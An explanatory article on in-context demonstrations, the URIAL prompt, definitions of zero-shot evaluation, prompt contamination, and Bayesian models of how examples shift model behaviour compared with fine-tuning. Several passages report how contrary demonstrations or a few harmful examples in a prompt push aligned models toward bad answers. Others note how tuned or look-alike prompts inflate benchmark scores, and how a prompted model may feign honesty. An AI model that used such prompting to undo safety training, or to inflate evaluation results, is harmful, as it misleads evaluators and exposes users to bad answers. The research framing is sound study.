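# In-context demonstrations, alignment and zero-shot evaluation of language models

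## What it means for a model to need examples in its prompt

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and produces a base model. A base model continues text fluently, but developers have not yet trained it to do what a person asks. Most familiar chatbots run on aligned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to be helpful, honest and safe. "Aligned" here means only that a model has had this further training, and tests are used to measure how well it worked.

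The further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. An early and widely copied example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the first model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

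The prompt can also change what a model does, without changing its weights. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. Besides the user's question, it may contain a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from the developer, and demonstrations, which are worked examples, usually a question with its answer, placed before the real question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called the change in behaviour that this material causes in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3.

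*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) represents a base model as a function f(x; θ) of an input text x and weights θ. Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights β, and the effect carries over to every later x. In-context learning changes only x, and its effect lasts as long as the added text stays in the prompt. In-context alignment means making a base model act as an assistant using only demonstrations and instructions in x.

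### One question, asked three ways

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment research, gave reporters the same illustration, a request for the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

GPT-3 may not answer the request at all without examples in the prompt. According to Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), it might continue with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), it might discuss gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Both are sensible predictions, because a line like that on a random web page could easily belong to a list of exercises. Lin and colleagues report that base models in this position tend to repeat the question, invent further questions, add surrounding context, or answer in a rambling and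 unhelpful way.

Leike described what GPT-3 might do, and Ouyang and colleagues print actual outputs of the same kind. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. GPT-3 did answer the coding question about half the time, so the problem was at least partly that it did not reliably treat the question as something to answer.

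The best-known prompt that puts demonstrations before the user's request is URIAL, which Lin and colleagues published in 2023. It opens with an instruction describing a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three queries with carefully styled answers. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a version whose queries ask for common types of renewable energy, the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the proper way to deep-fry a turkey. The answer about the friend expresses sympathy, declines, and suggests going to the authorities. The user's question comes last, under the same heading as the other queries, followed by an answer heading with nothing after it. If the user asks the model to explain the moon landing to a child, the likeliest continuation is an explanation. The three demonstrations have nothing to do with space or children,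 but they establish what sort of document the model is continuing.

An aligned model answers a request given without examples. Axios quotes InstructGPT's reply, which begins, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers compare outputs on prompts from their customers. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 without demonstrations 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few demonstrations 71% of the time, so the demonstrations narrowed the gap. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes GPT-3 as a model that people had to coax with engineered prompts, and fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities it already had. A model needs examples for a behaviour, then, if the behaviour appears reliably only when they are in the prompt, whatever abilities the weights contain. This need is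 a matter of degree, and a model can have it for some behaviours and not others.

### What counts as zero-shot

A "shot" is a demonstration of the task. Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" for a test whose prompt contains several demonstrations (for GPT-3, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit), "one-shot" for a test with one, and "zero-shot" for a test with none, only an instruction in words. They noted that usage was already inconsistent, because some researchers used "zero-shot transfer" for any method that left the weights unchanged, even when the prompt was full of demonstrations.

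*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines zero-shot more loosely than the GPT-3 paper does. Its benchmark has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and a test counts as zero-shot if nobody updates the weights and the prompt contains no examples from TruthfulQA. The default prompt contains six ordinary trivia questions with answers. They differ from the benchmark in style and content, so the prompt meets this definition, but under the GPT-3 paper's definition they are six demonstrations. One of them asks for the square root of a banana and gives the answer "I have no comment", a kind of reply that TruthfulQA scores as truthful.

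A model's zero-shot score can depend on how "zero-shot" is defined. The largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions with the six pairs in its prompt, and to 28.9% with only the question. Either figure could appear in a table as "GPT-3, zero-shot". Part of the gap comes from how Lin, Hilton and Evans built the benchmark. They tested questions on GPT-3 with the six pairs in its prompt and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without that filter. On those, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.284 with the six pairs and 0.315 without them. That gap is in the same direction as the one on the full set and about half the size.

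A benchmark can also leak into a prompt through the choice of wording. A researcher can try twenty wordings of an instruction and report only the best score. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much this inflates a model's results. They took 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with an average of 12 candidate wordings for each, and gave nine models five demonstrations at a time. When they chose the wording using only those five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than with the best wording, as identified on a large set of further examples. For the largest GPT-3 model, choosing with the five examples found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Earlier work had routinely chosen wordings using such larger sets, so they conclude that it overestimated what models could do with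 only a few examples. TruthfulQA's "true zero-shot" setting adopts this idea by including no examples from the benchmark in the prompt and not tuning the prompt or settings on its questions.

That leaves four settings in circulation:

| Setting | Demonstrations of the tested task | Other demonstrations | Prompt tuned on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Yes | Possible | Possible |
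| Zero-shot for the benchmark | None from the benchmark | Possible | Possible |
| True zero-shot | None from the benchmark | Possible | No |
| Strict zero-shot | None | None | Possible |

A strict zero-shot prompt is not always a true zero-shot prompt, because someone may have tuned its instruction on the test. A true zero-shot prompt can also contain demonstrations. Whether a prompt counts as few-shot or zero-shot for the benchmark depends on how broadly one defines "the task". For example, six trivia questions are demonstrations if the task is question answering, but not if it is resisting misconceptions.

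Huang and colleagues' tests of in-context alignment mix these categories. They call the tests zero-shot, but the base models had the three URIAL demonstrations in their prompts and the aligned models had none, so only the aligned models were tested zero-shot in the strict sense. They also picked the best prompt for each model size using questions from a collection that draws in part on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. MT-Bench was one of the four benchmarks they then reported, so the choice of prompt may not have been blind for that benchmark.

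### Three questions, and two kinds of contamination

Disputes about examples often mix up a question of fact, a question of standards and a question of measurement.

A base model's behaviour clearly depends on the demonstrations in its prompt, which can make it worse as well as better. When Lin, Hilton and Evans gave GPT-3 three demonstrations of a conspiracy theorist answering questions, its rate of true answers fell to 12.5%. For aligned models, experiments are needed to establish whether behaviour depends on demonstrations, and how strongly.

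Whether an aligned model should behave well without demonstrations is a question of standards, and evidence that a model depends on demonstrations does not settle it. Someone can accept that a base model behaves badly without its three examples and still think it is a perfectly good assistant with them.

A score that a model earns with demonstrations may overstate its alignment, depending on what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a company sells a base model with the URIAL prompt permanently attached. A test with the same prompt fairly measures the product's safety. But reporting that score as a property of the weights would mislead anyone who downloaded them and ran them without the prompt. And if the testers had replaced the prompt's three fixed examples with ones that closely resembled the test questions, the score would be too high for the product as well.

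This last case is prompt contamination, in which test questions or close variants of them appear among the demonstrations. It can happen without any intent to cheat. Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with a method that searches an index of 800,000 instructions and answers for those closest in meaning to each incoming question, then uses them as demonstrations. Because the method selects for similarity, the prompt can include the answer to a benchmark question if the index contains that question or a paraphrase of it.

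Training contamination occurs when test material also appears in a model's training data. Brown and colleagues worried about it because GPT-3's training text came largely from the open web, which also contains test questions. They found a minimal effect on most of their datasets, and for the few where contamination could have inflated the results, they withheld the score or marked it. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against a related problem by splitting their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

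Contamination in the prompt and contamination in the weights call for different remedies. Anyone with the full prompt can check it for contamination, and deleting the demonstrations removes the problem. Deleting them doesn't help if the model was trained on the test questions, so even a strict zero-shot test can be contaminated. A clean training set is not enough either if the prompt includes demonstrations that someone chose for their similarity to the test.

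### The case for good behaviour without examples

Huang and colleagues argue that aligned models should have zero-shot ability "to eliminate the influence of similar examples in the few-shot context". The reasoning is roughly that a few-shot prompt for a benchmark contains examples that resemble the questions, so a model may answer well by picking up their pattern. A high score then doesn't show whether the model is well aligned or just follows whatever pattern it finds. Any good behaviour that remains without the examples must have another source.

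This argument is sound for testing, within the limit just described that "somewhere else" may be a contaminated training set. It justifies leaving similar examples out of a test because they muddy the measurement, but it does not by itself show that a model is worse for needing *dissimilar* examples, such as three fixed ones about turkeys and solar panels. Huang and colleagues keep three such examples in their own tests, so they evidently do not object to them. The claim that needing even dissimilar examples makes a model worse requires other support, and there are two good candidates.

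In practice, users seldom supply demonstrations, and an assistant has to work for the people who actually use it. Some evidence comes from the customer prompts OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. Half of those in the test set were 49 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for a worked example. Ouyang and colleagues also give typical requests for each kind of model, and those sent to GPT-3 contain more explicit prompting, such as several labelled tweets before the one to classify. People wrote fewer demonstrations for InstructGPT, which did not need them, though some still included examples, for instance to set up a sarcastic chatbot. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that users provide examples more often, by 13.4 percentage points, in conversations that produce an artifact such as a document or code, so examples are not rare in some kinds of work. But those users are probably showing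 the model what they want made, and it would be odd to rely on them to demonstrate honesty as well. Users with bad intentions will not include examples of the model politely refusing.

The other candidate concerns failures that nobody has foreseen. Developers can demonstrate how to respond to a request for help with torture because they have thought of that request, but they can't write demonstrations for situations that have not occurred to anyone. Ouyang and colleagues make a similar point about cost, saying that it is prohibitively expensive for people to supervise a model on every task it performs. They were encouraged that InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, though both made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. Alignment should generalize in the same way, producing good behaviour in situations its examples do not cover.

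Fine-tuning also uses examples, which weakens this argument. InstructGPT learned from about 13,000 written answers and still had unforeseen gaps. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of prompts with false premises in the training set. URIAL's three demonstrations also carry over to topics far from their own, or the prompt would be useless. Both methods generalise from a finite set of cases, and only experiments can show which generalises further and to which kinds of behaviour.

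### The case for judging the whole system

A deployed model's input almost always includes the developer's system prompt, followed by the conversation so far, and often retrieved documents and the output of software tools. One can reasonably argue that developers should align and test the model together with all of this text. On this view, a prompt that reliably produces good behaviour is a component of the system like any other, and there is little reason to test the model without it.

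*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) defines deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, tools, user interface) and C is the context of use (who the users are, what they are doing, who oversees the system). For example, two hospitals could use the same model to advise doctors. One passes each question straight to the model, which answers a question about a drug interaction as asked. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The weights are identical, so no test of the weights alone could tell the two systems apart. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, it also noted that safety depends on how a model is deployed as well as on the model,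 and listed its content filters and monitoring for misuse.

Examples can also clarify what a task requires. Brown and colleagues remark that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", even for people. A competent person told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would have to guess which columns to include, unless given a sample row. A model that needs the row lacks information that only the requester has, which is not a defect of alignment. The complaint against needing examples applies mainly where they supply the disposition to help, tell the truth or refuse, rather than a format.

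A system prompt made up of instructions contains no demonstrations, so a strict zero-shot test can include it without conflicting with the demand for good behaviour without demonstrations. Conversation history is harder to reconcile with that demand. After one exchange, the prompt contains a question and its answer, which have the same form as a demonstration, and every further exchange adds another. Strict zero-shot conditions therefore hold only for the opening turn of a chat. A model that behaves well on that turn may still drift later if the earlier turns show bad behaviour, and a user who controls the text can write such turns deliberately. Tests without demonstrations cannot detect that weakness.

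The weak point of the whole-system view is that it depends on the prompt working reliably. A developer who relies on a prompt for good behaviour has to make sure that it is present in every use, including uses by people who download the weights and write their own prompts. The prompt also has to work with the model it is used with. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models under four kinds of scaffolding, producing 180 transcripts in all. One scaffold, a prompt that explicitly asked the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for this to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. If a developer keeps a prompt but changes the model, the old test results therefore do not carry over to the new system.

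## Theory: how examples in a prompt change what a model does

Nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from examples in a prompt, and few documents in its training data look like a list of questions with sample answers. A theory of demonstrations has to explain why they work, and why URIAL's three demonstrations also work for unrelated questions. In the most developed theory, the prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing.

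### The prompt as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that training on coherent documents makes a model infer hidden properties of a text, which the paper calls concepts, and that demonstrations exploit the same ability. For example, a biography in an encyclopedia usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the later words better if it can tell from the earlier ones that the text is a biography. The paper illustrates the effect of demonstrations with a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

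In this theory the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The first factor is the prediction the model would make if the concept were certain. The second is the weight on that concept, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to how common the concept was in training multiplied by how probable the prompt is under it. Each demonstration shifts weight towards the concepts it fits better. After n demonstrations, the likelihood of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If r is negative, the relative likelihood shrinks exponentially as n grows, and the weight concentrates on θ*.

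The joins between examples complicate the proof. In a real biography "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", so every join is improbable text under any concept. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions still converge on the best possible ones if every rival concept θ satisfies

Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up how far the rival's predictions diverge from the right ones over the tokens j of one example. The right side bounds the error that a join introduces. Longer examples meet the condition more easily because they carry more information per join. Both the questions and the answers in the demonstrations supply information, which may partly explain why demonstrations with random labels can still help.

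To test the theory, they trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with the length of each example. It stayed flat when all the training documents shared one concept, and in-context learning failed for concepts absent from the training documents. On this account, demonstrations only select something the model has already learned. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes a less restrictive model, in which examples re-weight the known tasks and also shift the tasks themselves towards what the examples imply.

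For alignment, the relevant concepts are the kinds of character that could be speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a patient, honest answer about turkeys in the prompt is evidence about which character is speaking, and the same character would also answer a question about the moon.

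### From odds to a formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reduce the theory to two alternatives, such as assistant behaviour and everything else. They work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, +3 means about 95%, and −3 about 5%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, so on the logarithmic scale the evidence simply adds up. Their formula is

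log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log-odds with no demonstrations, N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets how strongly they count, and α discounts later ones. The last term covers activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector of size m to the model's activations while it runs. Without steering, the two behaviours are equally likely at the crossover point, N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues call the fitted probability a belief, but it only describes the model's outputs.

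The term b lumps together everything the weights contribute. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, whose persona experiments fit the same curve, separate out the effect of fine-tuning in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong:

log-odds of a behaviour = prior + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt

Under this formula, whether a model needs examples depends on its starting log-odds. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a base model starts at −2 for assistant behaviour, or a probability of 12%. Three demonstrations worth +2 each raise it to +4, or 98%. Fine-tuning worth +6 reaches the same point with an empty prompt. The two systems behave identically while the demonstrations are in the base model's prompt, but without them the base model returns to 12%.

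A second invented example concerns two aligned models. With an empty prompt, the log-odds of assistant behaviour are +6 for Model A and +9 for Model B. Each contrary demonstration, which shows an assistant behaving badly, lowers either model's log-odds by 0.75, no matter how many came before it.

| Contrary demonstrations | A: log-odds | A: good behaviour | B: log-odds | B: good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
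| 0 | +6 | 99.75% | +9 | 99.99% |
| 4 | +3 | 95.3% | +6 | 99.75% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | +3 | 95.3% |
| 12 | −3 | 4.7% | 0 | 50% |

Without demonstrations, A misbehaves about once in 400 questions and B about once in 8,000. On a strict zero-shot test of 200 questions, A has a 61% chance of a perfect score and B a 98% chance, so both score 100% about six times in ten. With eight contrary demonstrations in the prompt, the same 200 questions would draw about 100 bad answers from A and 9 or 10 from B. Near the top of the scale, a large difference in log-odds makes a tiny difference in percentage. To detect it, a tester has to ask thousands of questions or move both models' scores towards the middle of the scale. Discounting later demonstrations makes the hidden difference in crossover points larger. If α were 0.5 and A still crossed over at 8 demonstrations, B would cross over at 18.

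### Copying, task vectors and gradient descent

Bayes' rule describes how a prompt changes the output, but not which computations in the network cause the change. Three other accounts start from those computations. They also make different predictions about demonstrations that closely resemble the question, and these predictions are relevant to prompt contamination.

The formula above only counts demonstrations, so a look-alike counts as much as any other. In Xie and colleagues' fuller theory, a prompt full of look-alikes supports both a narrow concept (how to answer this type of question) and a broad one (a helpful assistant). Both concepts predict a good answer to the next similar question, but only the broad one carries over to different questions.

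The most concrete of the rival accounts is that the model copies from the prompt. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads that complete the pattern [A][B]…[A] with [B]. One head records which token came just before each position. The other uses those records to find where the current token last appeared and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) points out that a model translating a new sentence containing "I" and "like" could reuse the translations of those words from earlier in the prompt. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a looser form of matching that completes similar patterns as well as identical ones.

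If demonstrations work mainly because the model copies from them, a single demonstration that closely resembles the test question should have a large effect, and the model should repeat that demonstration's answer whether it is right or wrong. An unrelated demonstration would offer little to copy beyond its format and stock phrases. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which removing induction heads eliminated most in-context learning, but also a later finding that nearly all heads contribute something to copying. The evidence is less direct for large models than for small ones, because the 2022 paper identifies induction heads in large models by their copying behaviour instead of tracing the circuit.

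A task vector, also called a function vector, is a pattern of activations that encodes a task, such as "give the opposite word". The demonstrations produce this vector, and researchers can insert it into a run without demonstrations to get the model to perform the task. Steering in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues works similarly. On this account, the demonstrations' resemblance to the question should add little once they have identified the task, because the vector encodes the task and not the individual answers. More demonstrations should also give a clearer vector, but Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from several examples and scaled to equal size had a weaker effect than a vector from a single query.

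The remaining account compares in-context learning with fine-tuning, which works by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce the error on some examples. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that a transformer, the network design behind language models, can carry out steps of this kind while processing a prompt. The simplest case is a linear model with weights W₀. After one step of size η on demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ), its prediction for a question x is

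W₀x + η Σ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

The first term is the prediction without demonstrations. Each demonstration adds a correction for the model's error on that demonstration, multiplied by xᵢ·x, which is larger when the demonstration is more similar to the question. Attention also gives more weight to closer matches, and *The Bayesian Reflex* compares it to a kernel smoother, a statistical method that averages nearby data points. A demonstration's influence should therefore fall gradually as it becomes less similar to the question. A transformer can work this way, but that does not show that trained language models do. The match with fine-tuning also cannot be exact in a deep network, because a gradient step on an early layer uses information from later layers, which a single pass through the network has not yet computed when it reaches the early layer.

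These accounts could all be partly right, since attention heads might carry out something close to a Bayesian update. To help tell the accounts apart, researchers could take a prompt with correct demonstrations on other topics and add one that resembles the test question but has a wrong answer. The copying account predicts that the model will repeat the wrong answer, while the task-vector account predicts that it will mostly answer correctly.

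### Which predictions have held up

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled prompts with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of one personality, then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question the same way. Across five personalities, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, and predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B gave similar overall fits, although the 70B model switched after only a few examples. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits the models were already likely to show.

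These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. The formula, which has four adjustable parameters, only had to predict results at steering strengths between and around those already used to fit it. The discount α comes from earlier measurements of how models respond to long prompts. Without it, the paper's version of Bayes' rule would have evidence grow in direct proportion to N. Very strong steering pushed answers to chance level, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

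The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual ones, so it is of limited help to a developer worried about the single worst prompt. It uses a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms, but when Xie and colleagues reordered the same four examples, their small model's accuracy varied by 10 to 40%. In some settings a few correct examples gave worse results than none, perhaps because the prompt's unfamiliar layout interfered with the model's predictions.

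A good fit is also weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because other curves fit too. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian curve with three others on seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, with the Bayesian curve at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In toy models, the Bayesian curve was better than the others at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

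Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a stricter test. They gave a model some data whose order does not matter and recorded its prediction for a new data point. They then had it generate further data points, added these to the prompt, and recorded its prediction again. A Bayesian learner's prediction should stay the same when averaged over many repeats, because its own output contains no new information. In some settings, the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted, especially over long runs.

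More recent models also depart from Bayes' rule. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by giving them evidence that a sequence followed a more complex rule than it first appeared to. When the prompt included three exceptions that pointed to the complex rule, the models' predictions moved 9 to 43% as far as Bayes' rule required. A low prior cannot explain this, since a Bayesian learner that gave the complex rule a prior of 0.5% would have moved more than 80% of the way. The formula is therefore better read as a summary of average behaviour than as a description of what the network computes.

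Even as a summary, this account does not predict how much effect a demonstration will have. Berczi and colleagues found that up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds produced essentially no change of persona. They suggest that the facts must point to a well-known character in the training data, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The effect also depends on how the examples are presented. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same eight harmful answers into prompts either as demonstrations or as documents to consult. On a Gemini model, the demonstrations led to bad answers to unrelated questions 30 to 32 percentage points more often than the documents did, while several other models showed no gap.

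*Stories in Space* (2026) extends the belief model beyond a single two-way choice, to a space of six emotions tracked through a story. Describing an assistant's behaviour would also take more than one scale, because an assistant can be honest but unhelpful, or helpful but reckless.

### Does fine-tuning only move the starting point?

The additive formula assumes that fine-tuning changes the starting log-odds but not how much each demonstration shifts them. If so, enough contrary examples will always outweigh the fine-tuning, unless later examples have less effect or the prompt runs out of room. If fine-tuning can also reduce the effect of each demonstration, two models with the same zero-shot score may differ greatly in how well they resist a bad prompt.

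One common form of fine-tuning gives the assumption some theoretical support. In reinforcement learning, developers can penalise a model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, with β setting the strength of the penalty. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the known result that, if this training reaches its optimum, the log-odds between two answers equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. If the reward favours the good answer by the same margin with and without contrary demonstrations in the prompt, training adds the same constant to the log-odds in both cases, so the demonstrations shift the log-odds by the same amount as they did before training.

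Small networks came close to this ideal when β was at least 0.04. However, most current recipes set β to zero, which removes the guarantee. Supervised fine-tuning also lacks it. In one experiment, it left only 15% of a network's original response to information that the training answers ignored, although the activations still contained that information.

The most direct evidence from real models comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted curves of both versions reached the same plateau. In toy models, small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, also changed the toy models' predictions within each task, and all four curves fitted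 worse as this training continued.

Fine-tuning can multiply log-odds as well as add to them. In small transformers, Li, Chen and colleagues found that removing one type of rule from the later training data cut its implied prior from 25% to about one in 25 million. Changing the objective from scoring the predicted probabilities to rewarding correct answers left the prior unchanged but multiplied the log-odds of the predictions by eight to ten. If something similar happened to an assistant, zero-shot scores could be badly misleading. For example, if the log-odds of the invented Model A were doubled, they would start at +12 and fall by 1.5 with each contrary demonstration. The model would still reach even odds after 8 demonstrations, but its failure rate with an empty prompt would drop from one in 400 to about one in 160,000.

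Berczi and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, using normal assistant answers in the prompt to undo a persona that fine-tuning had created in GPT-4.1. The answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, and 14% after five. The additive formula predicts a similar decline even if the extra fine-tuning didn't make the model less responsive to its prompt. The persona appeared 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five, or log-odds of +0.9 and +4.6. If the normal answers shifted both log-odds by −3 (an invented figure), the persona would still appear 11% of the time after two passes and 83% after five.

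Berczi and colleagues also found that after one or two passes, the first four to eight normal answers made the persona *more* likely, which cannot happen if each answer subtracts a fixed amount. They suspect that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and brought out the persona before the content of the answers could suppress it.

The shift from fine-tuning also varies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) links how far a trained behaviour spreads to how the persona that the training context brings out compares with the model's default. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained persona appears inside and outside the domain of its training data. The two rates often fall on a straight line when plotted against each other on a probit scale, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100 much as log-odds do. The line is steeper when training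 changes only early layers than when it changes only deep ones.

Training can also improve in-context learning directly. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), both supervised and reinforcement training on predicting mathematical functions reduced the error regardless of the number of examples, though part of the improvement may come from a better starting guess about the functions.

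To separate a change in the starting point from a change in the pull, researchers would need curves from the same model before and after each stage of fine-tuning. The main tests by Bigelow and colleagues don't include these because they used only instruction-tuned models. Arora and colleagues have one such before-and-after pair, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

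## Experiments comparing examples in the prompt with fine-tuning

In the additive formula, prompting and fine-tuning can have the same effect on a base model. Since 2021, researchers have tested how similar their effects are in practice by giving a base model demonstrations and comparing its answers with those of a fine-tuned version. Prompting looked strongest relative to fine-tuning in 2023. Results since then have been more favorable to fine-tuning, partly because the fine-tuned models improved and partly because researchers chose tests that the demonstrations did not suit.

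### The first assistant prompts

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early experiment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before the team had built any tests. The team then wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer each model favoured. The prompt raised the scores and widened the advantage of larger models over smaller ones. Scores for harmlessness rose too, although none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

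A long prompt requires extra computation each time it is used and takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Askell and colleagues therefore wanted to move the prompt's effect into the weights. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would not have quite the same effect. They illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives 64 a very high probability as the next number, but a model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability as the start of a new text.

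Their solution, context distillation, trains a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original makes with it. For a fixed prompt C and ordinary text X, the training minimises

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, and KL measures how far the copy's predictions diverge from the original's. In terms of the additive formula, this turns a shift from the prompt into a shift from fine-tuning.

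The copy behaved much like the prompted original on many of the tests, and both produced less toxic text than the model without the prompt. Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that the copy is slightly worse. The contractors never compared either version with an unprompted model, because it would probably not have kept to the format of a conversation.

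Training can therefore copy good behaviour from a prompt into the model's weights, so that it persists without the prompt. But the trained model learns only what the prompt could produce, and Askell and colleagues expected that to be limited. They worried that a prompted model would imitate an assistant that seems honest instead of being honest about itself. For example, it might imply that it could book a flight when it could not.

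Ouyang and colleagues compared prompting with training on human feedback. Their labelers ranked GPT-3 without demonstrations lowest, then GPT-3 with a few demonstrations, then the model trained on written answers, and InstructGPT highest. They preferred InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, but far less work had gone into the prompt than into the training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the prompt that scored highest with the model trained to predict human preferences. About 40 contractors produced the data for InstructGPT.

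The test requests probably also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the fine-tuned models still won. But they left out the prompted GPT-3, reasoning that these requests were already designed to get good answers from GPT-3. The 71% figure therefore applies only to requests written for InstructGPT models.

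### URIAL against chat models

Lin and colleagues wrote their prompt much more carefully. The URIAL prompt in their paper is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long. They adapted its opening instruction from the one for Llama-2-chat, Meta's fine-tuned version of its base model Llama 2. Besides the queries about renewable energy and the friend who stole some money, the prompt includes one about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. They had noticed that ChatGPT often answers in lists, and they wrote the demonstrations in a similar style, with an engaging restatement of the question, numbered points with details, and a friendly summary.

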